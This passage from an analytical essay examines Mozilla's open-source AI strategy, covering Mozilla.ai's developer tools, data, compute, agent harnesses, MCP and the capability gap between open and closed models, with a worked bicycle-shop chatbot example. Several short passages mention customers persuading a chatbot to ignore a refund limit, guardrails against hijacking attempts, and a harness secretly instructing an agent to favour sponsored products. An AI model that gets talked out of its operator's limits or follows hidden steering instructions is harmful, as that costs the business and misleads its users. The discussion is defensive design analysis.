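However, the winner was a set of open standards, which are public rules for how computers exchange pages. Closed programs could follow these rules too, and Internet Explorer followed them well enough to take nearly the whole market. The closest equivalent in AI would be a common way for any model to connect to any tool, which closed models could use as easily as open ones.

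### Why LAMP spread

Suppose the bicycle-parts firm had opened its online shop in 2003. Its server would have run Linux, an operating system. When a customer clicked on a chain, Apache, a web server, would have received the request. A short program in the language PHP would have looked up the chain's price and the number in stock in MySQL, a database, and written them into a page, which Apache would have sent to the customer's browser.

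None of these four programs required a licence fee for this use, and all ran on ordinary PC hardware. Hosting companies could put many small sites on one machine and sell space for a few dollars a month, with all four already set up. Beginners could add a few lines of PHP to a page, upload it and see the result immediately. Krikorian says the combination won because it became easier to use than the commercial alternatives and let developers build things that no commercial platform would have prioritised. That seems right, and low cost was a large part of why it won.

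Mozilla's plan for AI follows this precedent most closely. Mozilla wrote in its 2025 strategy that open-source AI needs a "Linux-like breakthrough", and that nobody had yet done for the middle layer of AI what Linux distributions did in the 1990s. A distribution packages Linux with many other programs that its makers have made work together. Krikorian complains that nobody has done this tedious integration work for open AI.

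But Linux was just as free on desktop computers, and it lost there. Windows' share of desktops fell only from about 93 to 91 percent in the years after the US judgment, according to Digital Trends. The European Commission blamed the "applications barrier to entry", meaning that people want the operating system that runs their programs, and developers write programs for the system people already have. A company running web servers mostly wrote its own programs and had technical staff who could cope with Linux, so the lower price was enough to win it over. The price was not nearly enough to win over an office worker who needed Microsoft Word.

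### Closed platforms on open foundations

Krikorian concedes the main counterexamples only briefly, writing that Mozilla defended the open web "even as social networks and mobile platforms became walled gardens". They deserve more attention, partly because their owners built them with so much open software. Facebook began as a PHP site with a MySQL database. Free software made it cheap to start, but people joined because their friends were there, and a rival with better code could not move those friends to its own site.

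Google built its phone system, Android, on Linux and published the core code, but kept its app store and its own popular apps closed. For most of the iPhone's history, Apple has required every iPhone browser, including Firefox, to display pages with Apple's own engine. Mozilla's open alternative was Firefox OS, a phone system based on web technology. It reached shops in 2013, and Mozilla gave up on phones within about three years. Firefox now has less than 1 percent of mobile browsing.

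Open systems could win or lose in AI. A developer who sends requests to a model through an API is in roughly the same position as a company choosing server software in 2003, and can switch to another model if it tests well. An assistant that comes as the default on a phone and remembers years of conversations is more like Internet Explorer or Facebook. Krikorian's worry about Layer 8 is mainly about assistants of this kind, where the history is discouraging, but his plan for 2026 is mostly for developers, where the history is much better.

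### Cheap copies, costly answers

Firefox and LAMP also had an economic advantage that AI lacks. Mozilla could give Firefox to another million people for almost nothing, because each copy ran on the user's own computer and used little of its power. Mozilla acknowledges in its strategy that AI has "significant marginal costs per user" (the costs of serving each additional user) and that this challenges the usual economics of software. Krikorian doesn't mention this in his post.

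Each time the firm's chatbot replies, somebody has to pay for the chip and the electricity. A model with 8 billion parameters does about two arithmetic operations per parameter for every token it handles. With 1,750 tokens of instructions, question and answer, one reply takes about 28 trillion operations, or fewer if the program can reuse some of the work from earlier requests.

Closed providers also pay for computing, so this cost does not directly favour them, but it makes open AI a weaker bargain than Linux was. A firm that chose Linux saved the entire licence fee, whereas a firm that chooses an open-weight model saves the closed provider's markup but still pays for computing. A firm that runs the model on its own machine may even pay more per answer, because a large provider keeps its chips busy by processing many customers' requests together, while the bicycle firm's machine sits idle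 for most of the night. Companies that host open models can share chips among customers in the same way, so which option is cheaper depends on current prices.

Frontier AI models are also built differently from Linux. Linus Torvalds started Linux in 1991 on his own PC, and thousands of people later contributed small changes that the project could test and add one at a time. Training a frontier model takes a huge number of specialised chips working together, and volunteers can't easily improve the result piece by piece. Mozilla accepts in its strategy that AI's need for computing power favours big companies, and says open source would have "a much better chance" with designs that need less of it or distribute it. Mozilla planned to work with Flower, a start-up it has backed, to explore federated training, in which separate machines train a shared model together.

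Supporters of open AI have a good reply, which is that training is expensive but the maker pays for it only once. Anyone can then copy the weights as freely as code. The 16-gigabyte file that the bicycle firm downloads costs the maker almost nothing to share, and a million other firms can use it without further training. Nobody can revoke the copies once they have been downloaded. On this view, open AI needs only a few organisations willing to pay for training and publish the weights, and everyone else can build on them much as they built on Linux.

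This reply is convincing for existing models but less so for future ones. When Oracle, which sells its own closed database, acquired MySQL in 2010, some of MySQL's original developers had already started a separate version, MariaDB, from the published code and could keep improving it. People who have a model's weights can tune it for their own purposes fairly cheaply, but somebody has to pay for another large training run to keep up with the frontier. Firefox had years to catch up while Microsoft neglected its browser, whereas open models have to catch up with companies that replace their products quickly. Anthropic, for example, retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 after 14 months.

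## How would Mozilla's open AI stack work?

Mozilla can't do much about how fast closed models improve, and most of what Krikorian proposes to build surrounds the model. He thinks open AI is losing because of "a developer experience problem", meaning that open models and the software around them are harder to use than their closed equivalents.

He is more right about the surrounding software than about the models. A developer can already get an answer from an open-weight model with one API call, because companies such as DigitalOcean host these models. But according to *Otari*, Mozilla.ai's 2026 launch post for its router of the same name, a developer who moves from Claude or GPT to an open-weight model loses the web search, code execution and spending controls that came with the closed one. The developer then has an API that only accepts and returns text, and has to rebuild the rest.

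Krikorian identifies four "tipping points" where he thinks habits are not yet fixed and effort could still change them. They match the four layers of Mozilla's proposed stack.

| Layer | Closed AI today | Krikorian's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Developer interfaces | One company's API, tools and billing | Tools and guardrails that work with any company's models |
| Data | Companies take it without asking, and keep what their users add | Datasets with a known source, consent and terms |
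| Models | Very large ones that only the richest labs can train | Smaller, specialised ones that people can inspect and swap |
| Compute | A handful of giant cloud companies | Machines spread across many owners and places |

Mozilla has done by far the most on the first layer.

### The developer tools

In January, Krikorian called the planned framework "any-suite". Mozilla.ai has since presented it as the "Choice-first Stack", a set of free tools that developers can use together or separately. These are the main ones, along with two that Mozilla.ai offers beside the stack:

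- any-llm is a library, meaning code that a developer builds into a program. Each AI provider has its own way of formatting requests and reporting errors, and any-llm translates between them. The documentation's *Introduction* shows a program putting a question to an OpenAI model, then putting one to an Anthropic model after changing only the names of the model and the provider.
- any-guardrail does a similar job for guardrail models, which screen text for things like abuse, private details or attempts to hijack a chatbot. Dozens of these models exist, each with its own labels and format.
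- mcpd looks after an agent's tools. In *Meet mcpd*, Mozilla.ai compares it to the list of components that programmers keep with an ordinary application. One file records which tools the agent uses and in exactly which versions, so that the agent works the same way on a laptop as on the company's servers.
- tinyagent is a small harness. It runs a model in a loop, carries out the model's requests to use tools, and records the time, tokens and cost of each step.
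- llamafile packs a model's weights and the software that runs them into a single file, which works on Windows, macOS or Linux without installation and without an internet connection.
- Otari is built on any-llm but runs as a separate server, called a gateway, between a company's programs and its AI providers. The company keeps its real provider passwords on the gateway and gives each program a substitute, which it can cancel or limit to a monthly budget.

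The code for the Otari gateway, in the repository *otari*, has an Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anybody use, change or sell it. Companies that don't want to run it themselves can use Mozilla.ai's hosted version, Otari.ai.

Mozilla.ai seems to be phasing out another tool, any-agent, which gave developers one interface to seven agent frameworks, including LangChain and those of Google and OpenAI. Mozilla.ai extracted tinyagent from any-agent, and *mozilla-ai-tinyagent* says any-agent still works and includes tinyagent as one of its seven options. But *A Unified Foundation for AI Applications*, Mozilla.ai's description of the stack, now lists tinyagent where it used to list any-agent. By October 2026 the company's home page no longer listed any-agent among its tools, though the documentation is still online. Developers starting a project would be wise to treat any-agent as superseded.

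The change suggests that Mozilla.ai has narrowed its ambitions. Krikorian complained that the pieces of open AI don't fit together, and Mozilla.ai built any-agent to make other people's frameworks interchangeable. Tinyagent is one more framework, this time Mozilla.ai's own. Otari also has established competitors, such as LiteLLM, an older open-source gateway that offers one interface to many providers, with substitute keys and budgets.

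Krikorian promised that the framework would cover routing, evaluation, guardrails, memory and orchestration (coordinating the steps of a task). Mozilla.ai has released something for each, but memory looks least covered. The closest tool is cq, a shared store of lessons that agents consult before they act. This is different from an assistant's memory of a particular customer.

### One customer's question

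Suppose a customer of the bicycle-parts firm writes, "Order 4172 was the wrong chain. Can I send it back?" The firm built its chatbot with Mozilla.ai's tools and, for now, runs it on a closed OpenAI model.

1. The chatbot gives the message to any-guardrail, along with the firm's policy on what the bot may discuss, written in plain English. A model reads both and decides whether the message breaks the policy. A question about returns passes, while a request for tax advice would stop here.
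2. tinyagent assembles the prompt from the firm's instructions, the returns policy, the customer's message and a list of tools, one of which looks up orders. It sends the prompt to Otari.
3. Otari checks the chatbot's key and remaining budget, converts the request to the format OpenAI expects, and forwards it.
4. The model has no way of knowing when order 4172 arrived, so it replies with a request to use the order tool, with the number filled in.
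5. tinyagent runs the tool through mcpd. The firm's order system returns a delivery date, and tinyagent adds it to the conversation.
6. Otari sends the longer conversation to the model, which now writes an answer. The chain arrived nine days ago, so the customer can return it.
7. any-guardrail checks the answer against the policy, and the chatbot shows it to the customer.

Mozilla.ai's tutorial *Customer Service Policy Guardrail* teaches developers to build something very similar, an online shop's chatbot that screens both customers' messages and its own replies. The tutorial takes 15 to 20 minutes and costs 5 to 10 cents in API calls. Although it teaches Mozilla's open AI tools, its default guardrail is an OpenAI model, which requires an OpenAI key.

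Answering the question now takes four model calls instead of one, with two for the guardrail and two for the answer. The second answer call also resends the 1,500 tokens of instructions and policy. The chatbot becomes safer and better informed, but its main model processes at least twice as much text for each question. This matters less if the firm runs the model on a machine it already owns than if it pays by the token.

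### What happens when the firm swaps the model

The developer then replaces the OpenAI model with an 8-billion-parameter open-weight model that runs from a llamafile on the firm's own machine. This can require changing only the model's name and address in the code. The order tool, budgets, records and written guardrail policy stay the same.

The prompt also stays the same, which may be a problem. The developer spent a year adjusting it to one OpenAI model, adding a sentence whenever the bot rambled or promised something the firm doesn't offer. The new model behaves differently, so it may ignore some of those sentences and follow others too literally.

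Tools are riskier because the two models may differ in when they use the order tool, even though both receive the same description of it. If a customer forgets to give an order number, one model might prompt for it and another might make one up. A weak model might skip the lookup and invent a plausible delivery date. Otari can deliver tool requests from any model that supports tools, but it can't make the model choose the right tool.

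The firm's old test results don't apply to the new model either. If the OpenAI model answered 190 of 200 sample questions correctly, the firm still doesn't know how the new one will do. It can reuse the questions, which saves considerable work, but somebody has to run them again and read the answers. If the firm uses a model to grade the answers and replaces that model too, it can no longer compare the new score with the old one.

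Some features don't carry over between providers. When Mozilla.ai released a version of any-llm for the programming language Go, it supported eight providers but handled models' reasoning for only six. Otari supplies its own web search and its own sealed-off environment for running code, so both still work after a switch. But Mozilla.ai warns, in the blog summaries that accompany *How to plug an open-weight model into your coding agent*, that frontier models are becoming more closely tied to memory and working environments that their makers control. A customer whose agent keeps months of notes on a provider's servers can't move it just by changing a name in the code. If agents come to depend more on such features, tools like any-llm will cover less of what a customer needs to move.

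All of this makes "a single API call" a good description of starting with open AI and a poor one of switching to it.

Otari would have been useful on 12 June, when Anthropic had to turn off Fable 5. A company could have set a rule to send requests to an open-weight model whenever Fable 5 failed, and its chatbot would have kept answering, perhaps less well, without anyone having to intervene. Otari.ai launched with simple fallback rules of this kind. More elaborate routing was still to come, such as sending easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one, which would save a company the most money. Mozilla.ai says in *What is an LLM control plane?* that Otari "is still early".

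The same tools work equally well with closed models. Otari.ai sells access to frontier models by the token to customers who don't have their own accounts with the makers. This is consistent with Krikorian's aim of choice and competition, but Otari could succeed commercially without moving much work to open models. It could also make companies more comfortable with renting, since they would know they could leave. The share of customers' requests that go to open-weight models would therefore be a better measure of the strategy's success than the number of companies using Otari.

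A company that runs Otari itself also gets only partial privacy. Mozilla.ai doesn't see the company's prompts and answers, but OpenAI still receives any that Otari forwards to it.

### Data with a known source

AI companies trained their early models largely on whatever they could collect from the web. Krikorian thinks this norm is breaking down, and wants a market in which developers know where a dataset came from and who has rights to it. He also describes a cycle that favours the big platforms, in which data improves their models, better models improve their applications, and people using them produce more data that only the platform can use.

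The developer tools already help a little with the flywheel. If the bicycle firm runs its own gateway and keeps its own records, it will have 365,000 customer questions after a year. With its customers' permission, it could use them to test models or tune a small one.

The Mozilla Data Collective helps people share datasets on their own terms. Its best-known dataset is Common Voice, which Mozilla started in 2017 because most speech software worked only in a few major languages. Volunteers read sentences aloud on a website, and others listen and vote on whether each recording matches its sentence. By March 2024, Common Voice had about 31,000 hours of recordings in 124 languages, of which volunteers had checked about 20,000 hours, and it has grown since. In October 2025, Mozilla stopped distributing new copies through other sites, including Hugging Face, and made the Data Collective the only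 official source.

Common Voice shows that people will give data to a project they trust, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a data market can pay them. Mozilla releases the recordings under CC0, a public-domain dedication that lets anyone use them commercially for free, so there is no sales revenue to share with contributors. The Data Collective's other contributors can choose stricter terms. A Welsh broadcaster, for example, could let universities use its archive for free and charge companies.

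Krikorian promises contributors a share in "the economic value" of their data but names no prices, percentages or method for dividing the money. Paying individuals a worthwhile amount would be hard. If a company paid $50,000 for recordings by 10,000 volunteers, and the marketplace took no fee, each volunteer would get $5. The idea works better for a broadcaster, an archive or a language association, which could receive one useful payment and decide with its members how to spend it.

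Contributors also have less control over their data once a model has been trained on it. A speaker can ask a marketplace to stop distributing a recording, but developers have no reliable way to remove its influence from a model already trained on it. A contributor who allows research use can't easily find out whether a buyer has also used the data to train a commercial product.

Licensed collections are also far too small to train a general language model. At 150 words a minute, 31,000 hours of speech comes to about 280 million words. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, tens of thousands of times as much. Common Voice is valuable because a few hundred good hours can greatly improve a speech recogniser for a neglected language. The Data Collective will probably matter most for this kind of work, and for tuning and testing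 models that others have trained on the open web. Most of the models in Krikorian's stack therefore still depend on the scraping he objects to.

### Small models

Krikorian wants the model layer to consist of smaller, specialised and interchangeable models. He argues that today's dominant design, the dense transformer, favours the biggest labs because only they can afford to train one at full size. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token.

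A small model is a sensible choice for a narrow task. The bicycle firm's chatbot doesn't need much general knowledge, because the prompt contains the returns policy and a tool supplies the delivery date. It has to interpret the question, pick the right tool and put the result into a clear sentence. Simpler jobs can use much smaller models. Mozilla.ai's encoderfile packages models that only sort text or images into categories, producing programs of tens to hundreds of megabytes. One of these could classify a message as being about a delivery or a return before it reaches a language model.

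Small models generally retain fewer facts than large ones, so they are a poor choice for open-ended questions unless they have a search tool. They also tend to struggle with long tasks, where mistakes accumulate. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't recover from errors completes a 50-step task about 60 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, it succeeds about 8 percent of the time. Real agents fix some of their mistakes, but a modest difference in per-step reliability can still greatly change how often they complete a long task. Carey (2026), in *Mozilla Report*, notes that Mozilla's own research found closed models still ahead on reasoning and complex agent work.

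A compressed model can have many parameters and still take up little memory. In 2026, Mozilla.ai updated llamafile to run Ternary Bonsai, a model with 27 billion parameters that takes up only 6 gigabytes. At the usual two bytes per parameter, it would need 54. "Ternary" means that each weight can take only three values, so it can be stored in less than two bits. A company can therefore run a model with more than three times as many parameters as the bicycle firm's in less than half the memory, with some loss of precision.

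Krikorian also lists "mixtures of experts" among the designs that could spread AI beyond the biggest labs. Such a model contains many groups of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token, so it needs much less computation than a dense model of the same size. However, the machine usually has to hold all the groups in memory. Mistral Large 4, which Otari offered from the day of its release, is a mixture of experts with a trillion parameters. Its weights take up 2,000 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 500 gigabytes at half a byte each. Few customers own machines that could run it, so most would have to rent it from a host.

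Mozilla has made open models easier to run and access, but it has left most of the training to others. Small models still depend on those who train large ones, since developers often train small models partly on the output of larger ones.

### Compute, the choke point

Krikorian thinks compute could hold back the other layers most, because access to specialised chips still determines who can train and run AI on a large scale. He proposes federated training, sovereign clouds and the use of idle graphics chips (GPUs). His plan is weakest on compute, though, because none of his five commitments for 2026 adds hardware.

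Federated training lets separate machines train one model without pooling their data. Each machine starts with the same weights and trains on its own examples for a while. It then sends its new weights to a coordinator, which averages them and sends back the result for the next round. Machines with more data usually count for more in the average. If a machine with 3,000 examples moves a weight to 0.40, and a machine with 1,000 examples moves it to 0.60, the new shared value is three-quarters of the first plus a quarter of the second, or 0.45.

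Flower, a start-up backed by Mozilla, makes open-source software for federated learning. Hospitals, for example, could use this method to jointly train a model to read scans while each keeps its own patients' records. It doesn't guarantee privacy, because an attacker can sometimes reconstruct training examples from the model weights a hospital sends, so careful developers add further protection.

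Large language models are harder to train this way because the machines have to send so much data. A home connection that uploads 20 megabits a second would need about an hour and 47 minutes to send the 16 gigabytes of an 8-billion-parameter model once. A 400-gigabit-a-second link in a data centre would need a third of a second. Engineers can reduce the delay by compressing the updates and averaging them less often. In 2025, Flower and another start-up, Vana, used GPUs in scattered locations to train a 7-billion-parameter language model called Collective-1. This showed that the method works for language models, though only for one far smaller than frontier models.

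Idle GPUs are plentiful, for instance in gaming computers, but hard to use for training. A machine training a model has to store the weights and information about how to adjust each one. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for an 8-billion-parameter model, which is several times the memory of a good gaming card. Training such a model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7 × 10²³ operations, which would take a card running at 50 trillion operations a second more than 450 years. Ten thousand cards could in theory finish in 17 days, if they ran continuously and never had to wait for each other.

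Spare cards are much better suited to running a finished model, since an 8-billion-parameter model fits on one of them. But the card's owner could read the prompts or switch the machine off halfway through an answer. An archive might use strangers' computers to transcribe old public broadcasts, but the bicycle firm shouldn't send them its customers' addresses.

A sovereign cloud is a set of data centres under the legal control of the country or institution that uses it. It is the most practical option for an organisation that fears another government's orders. A German ministry, for example, could run an open-weight model in a German-owned data centre, beyond the reach of an order like the one in June. Mozilla's first *State of Open Source AI* report, published in July 2026, counted 47 countries that restrict foreign processing of critical work.

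The ministry would still depend on foreign suppliers for new machines. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips used for advanced AI, and the US government already restricts their export to some countries. But a government that blocks shipments can't switch off chips that have already arrived, so a sovereign cloud that was cut off would decline gradually instead of shutting down suddenly. That is a big improvement for the ministry. A small firm renting space on the cloud would still depend on a provider, though one that answers to local courts.

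### From the model to the harness

By the middle of 2026, Krikorian was emphasizing the harness much more. The harness controls what information a model receives and keeps, and what it may do. He told Hendrix that putting a harness around a model makes it about 10 to 20 percent better at coding tasks, and that frontier labs "kind of don't want you to know about this". Smaller companies can write a good harness for much less money than it takes to train a model, so if he is right, harnesses are a good place for Mozilla to compete.

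He named no study, but several evaluations bear on the claim. On Terminal-Bench 2, which tests agents on command-line tasks, changing only the harness raised one model's success rate from 69.7 to 77.0 percent, or about 10 percent more tasks. The blogger msukhareva points to GPT-5.5, which scored 83.1 percent on a later version of the test in Codex, OpenAI's harness, and 78.0 percent in Terminus 2. The effect varies a lot between models. On the test's public leaderboard, Claude Haiku 4.5's scores differed by 22 points between two harnesses, while Gemini 3 Pro's differed by only 4 points across four harnesses.

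Leaderboards can mislead here, because the teams that submit results may also use different settings. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* reports a more careful experiment, which ran two recent coding models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, in three open-source harnesses on the same 50 tasks. For a given model, success rates differed by 0 to 8 percentage points between harnesses, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. Token use per solved task differed far more, by a factor of up to 40 between combinations of model and harness.

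Krikorian's range is therefore plausible for some models but too high as a general rule. These tests also compare one harness with another, while he was talking about adding a harness to a model. A model without a harness can't edit files or run commands, so it would fail most of these tasks. For whoever pays the bill, the 40-fold difference in tokens is arguably a better reason to care about harnesses than the difference in success rates.

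The largest differences appear when an open model is run outside its maker's harness. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, Mistral's Devstral Small 2 scored 68 percent in Mistral's harness and 56.4 percent in the open-source one used for the official leaderboard. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b fell from a published 62.4 percent to 26 percent. A developer who chooses a model for its published score and connects it to a different tool may get much worse results. This is the best evidence for Mozilla's view that open AI needs better surrounding software, and it also means published scores exaggerate how interchangeable open models are.

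In its July report, Mozilla went further than Krikorian had in June. It called the harness the layer that "matters most" and said that changing it can affect performance more than changing the model. This can be true when two models are close in ability, but no harness is likely to make the bicycle firm's 8-billion-parameter model as good as GPT-5.5 at a long programming job.

Closed companies can also build harnesses, and they have an advantage because they can train a model to work in the harness they plan to sell with it. GPT-5.5's better score in Codex may be an example. The stronger argument for an open harness is control. If a shopping agent favours sponsored products because its harness adds an instruction to do so, anyone can find that instruction in open code. An open harness won't reveal a preference in the model's weights, but it makes it easier to compare how another model handles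 the same request.

### A common plug

Agents need a way to connect to calendars, databases and shops. Without a standard, the makers of ten harnesses and a hundred tools might have to write a separate connection for each pairing, or a thousand in all. A standard reduces that to 110, because each harness and each tool needs only one connection to the standard.

Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol (MCP) for this purpose in November 2024, and in December 2025 gave it to a new fund at the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after shared software. A tool's owner sets up an MCP server, which lists what the tool can do and what information each action needs. The harness passes this list to the model. When the model outputs a request for an action, the harness sends it to the server and returns the result to the model. The bicycle firm's order lookup worked this way, and the firm didn't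 have to change the lookup when it switched models.

Krikorian compares MCP to HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. He imagines a newspaper offering its articles through MCP, so that a subscriber's agent could read them and the paper could set permissions and prices. But he is uneasy about what else agents might reach. One service, HumanAPI, lets an agent ask a person to do a physical task, such as collecting a package, and nobody has settled who is responsible if the request is improper.

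Closed products benefit from MCP too, as they do from the web's open standards. Every new MCP server makes both Claude and its open competitors more useful, which gave Anthropic a good commercial reason to give the protocol away. The most widely useful open piece of the agent stack therefore came from a company that keeps its models closed. Companies can keep their services closed even when the protocol is open. A shop, for example, can refuse agents it dislikes or serve only a partner's agents.

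### Who says yes to the agent?

A harness can prompt its user for approval before an agent does anything risky, but Mozilla's report found that users approve up to 93 percent of agents' requests, which it calls "consent fatigue". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported a figure of 97 percent for its coding agent.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. If an agent asks permission 100 times and three of the requests are dangerous, a perfectly attentive user would still approve 97 percent. But someone who has clicked "yes" thirty times in a row is unlikely to read the next request closely, and an approval rate doesn't show whether users refuse the dangerous requests.

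Anthropic responded by letting software make most of these decisions by default. It reported that this "auto mode" matched or beat manual review on every measure it tested. Mozilla.ai has kept manual review in Octonous, its agent for office work. *We're building a future where AI works for you* promises that users "review and approve each action before it runs". If Mozilla's own finding is right, this protects users less than it sounds.

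Limits that the model can't override are more dependable. msukhareva calls them "caps" and distinguishes them from instructions, which a model may ignore, and from tests, which find mistakes afterwards. Mozilla.ai similarly writes that a rule in a coding agent's instruction file "is an instruction, not a constraint". The bicycle firm could tell its chatbot never to refund more than $50, but a customer might persuade it to ignore the rule. If the refund tool itself rejects any larger amount, the customer can't get one by persuading the chatbot.

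An owner can set such limits in an open harness, check that they work, and remove them. Mozilla plans to build its own agentic harness and earn money from it, according to Open Source For You. So far it has tinyagent, which Mozilla.ai describes as a loop "you can read in one sitting", and Octonous, which customers use as a hosted service.

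## Are open models good enough and cheap enough to replace closed ones?

A harness can't fully make up for a weak model, so Mozilla's plan depends on open models being good. In January, Krikorian wrote that the gap in ability between open and closed models "is closing fast", and that running one's own models was becoming sound business. Mozilla and several research firms have since published figures that support a weaker version of each claim. For most of 2026, the best open-weight models have been roughly three or four months behind the best closed ones, and the gap has not narrowed much. Self-hosting can save money for companies with heavy, steady traffic, but it usually costs small firms more.

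### Mozilla's survey

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) came out on 14 July, and a second edition with newer figures followed on 15 September. Mozilla combined a survey of developers, other organisations' test results, and traffic data from OpenRouter, which gives developers access to many companies' models through one API. Mozilla has a stake in the answer, and Krikorian himself described the report as partly advocacy, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, which cites TIME.

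Mozilla's launch post gives the survey's sample as more than 950 developers, while Carey gives 1,494. SlashData, the research firm that ran the survey with Mozilla in May 2026, reports in *Open models lead developer adoption at 79%* that it questioned 1,494 developers who were adding AI to their applications. The main results come from this group. SlashData based its comparison of small and large companies on 954 professional developers, presumably the group Mozilla's post refers to.

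In that group, 79 percent used open models, 71 percent used closed ones, and half used both. But only 51 percent of those using open models had one in production (doing real work for real users), against 63 percent for closed models. These figures imply that about 40 percent of all the developers had an open model in production and about 45 percent had a closed one. This difference is smaller than the 12-point gap between users of each kind because more developers use open models.

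Mozilla blames the gap on missing tools and support, and the best evidence for this comes from large companies. Among professionals using closed models, 54 percent in small businesses have one in production, compared with 73 percent in large enterprises. For open models, the share rises only from 53 to 57 percent. SlashData reasons that if money or expertise were the obstacle, large enterprises would have overcome it. Developers who had given up on open models also complained more than those who stayed about operating them, but no more about cost.

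I would be wrong to read this as proof that the models are good enough, though.

In the survey, 17 percent of developers complained that open models didn't perform well enough. That is among the lowest figures in the survey, but even the most common complaint reached only 27 percent. Half of the developers use both open and closed models, and some may give the harder work to the closed one. They might not list performance as a problem, even if it is the reason their open model never reached production. The most common complaint was the high cost of infrastructure, even though advocates promote open AI partly on price.

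### Three percent of what?

In July, Mozilla announced that the performance gap between open and closed models had "narrowed to just 3%". Civic Tech Field Guide's *Mozilla's State of Open Source AI report* (2026) puts the average gap at 3.3 percent and notes that it had recently been zero. According to NoCode.tech's *Mozilla just published the definitive report on open source AI*, the gap Mozilla measured was 8 percent in January 2024 and had almost vanished by early 2025, but closed "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, then widened it again.

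Mozilla's launch post doesn't name the tests behind the average. The 8 percent starting point matches a figure in Stanford University's AI Index, which compared models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose between two anonymous answers. If Mozilla used the same method, a 3.3 percent gap would be about 50 points on a scale where the top models score around 1,500. With that gap, people would prefer the closed model's answer about 57 percent of the time. That lead is modest, but a percentage describes it poorly because the scale has no natural zero.

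In September, Mozilla reported the gap in points instead. The best open model was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines about ten tests, and five points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many more. Mozilla wrote that open models had "caught up", although the top four models on the Artificial Analysis index were all closed.

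### A third of usage, or a fifth?

Mozilla also reported that open models handle "roughly a third of real-world AI usage" but earn only 4 percent of the revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* gives the same revenue share but puts usage at 20 percent.

The 4 percent revenue share almost certainly belongs with the 20 percent token share. If open models process 20 percent of tokens for 4 percent of the money, closed models earn six times as much per token on average. According to Carey, a Linux Foundation analysis that Mozilla cites also gives a price ratio of six. If open models processed a third of the tokens, the ratio would be twelve. Mozilla seems to have combined a usage figure from one dataset with a revenue figure from another.

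The third is open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025, and it was out of date by the time Mozilla published it. By July 2026, open models handled most of OpenRouter's tokens, according to NeuronFeed's *Open-weight AI models capture majority of production tokens*. In August, eight of the ten most-used models there had open weights, and DeepSeek, a Chinese company, took first place in weekly requests after Google had held it for 51 weeks.

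However, OpenRouter is a poor guide to the whole market. It carries only 1 to 2 percent of the world's tokens and leans towards open models, according to TBPN Digest's *Chinese open-source models dominate OpenRouter charts* (2026). A company that has settled on Claude or GPT can buy it directly from the maker or through its cloud provider, so OpenRouter mostly attracts developers who compare prices and switch often. Its figures also leave out people who use the ChatGPT app, but also everyone who runs an open model on their own machines.

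Mozilla's July analysis used a dataset of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Fireworks, a company that hosts open models, was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August, so the dataset equals about two and a half days of Fireworks' traffic. Open models are clearly in heavy use outside OpenRouter, but neither a third nor a fifth is a reliable estimate of their market share.

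### How far behind in December?

One way to measure the gap is to find when a closed model first reached an open model's score. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this on 3 December with a version of Artificial Analysis's scores designed for comparisons over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337 points. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. An earlier version, Fable 5.1, had reached Kimi's level 93 days before, so Kimi was about three months behind.

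The lag was only 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November. It grows by a day each day until a better open model comes out, so the answer depends partly on when someone measures the lag. Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind on release, and DeepSeek's R1, whose release in January 2025 alarmed investors in American AI companies, was 130 days behind.

The findings collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* can be used to test whether the gap is "closing fast". Epoch put the average lag at three months in October 2025, shortly before Krikorian wrote. In May 2026 it put the lag since January at four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, up from about 7 points. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes this as a slight widening. Together with Raschka's December estimate of three months, these figures suggest that open models have improved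 about as fast as closed ones, which is impressive, but the gap has not been closing fast.

The gap in points has varied much more. On the Intelligence Index it was six points at the end of April, according to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). By mid-June it was nine, because Anthropic had released Fable 5. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that the best open model was then only 3.4 months behind the closed model it matched. The lag in months measures how long ago a closed model was as good as today's best open one, so it doesn't show how much the best closed model has improved since.

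Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Artificial Analysis index in October, three points behind Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Six weeks later it was 11 or 12 points behind the leaders (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). Better closed models had come out in the meantime. Kimi's own score had also fallen to 46 or 47. The model was the same, so its score must have fallen because Artificial Analysis changes its tests between versions of the index.

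The strongest case for Krikorian comes from Cloutier and colleagues, who divide the history of language models into eras. In each era, a closed company makes a breakthrough, then loses its lead as others work out how it was done. Open models took 8.5 months to match o1-preview, the OpenAI model that began the reasoning era in 2024, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which began the era of capable agents. By this account, catching up takes about half as long each time. But these figures only measure the time to match the model that began each era, and closed companies have usually released a better one by then.

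All these comparisons also use publicly available models. Closed companies often finish a model months before they release it, so open models are further behind the companies' internal models than the comparisons show. Anthropic's pause on releasing new frontier models could therefore narrow the gap between public models while leaving the gap with internal models unchanged.

### It depends on the task

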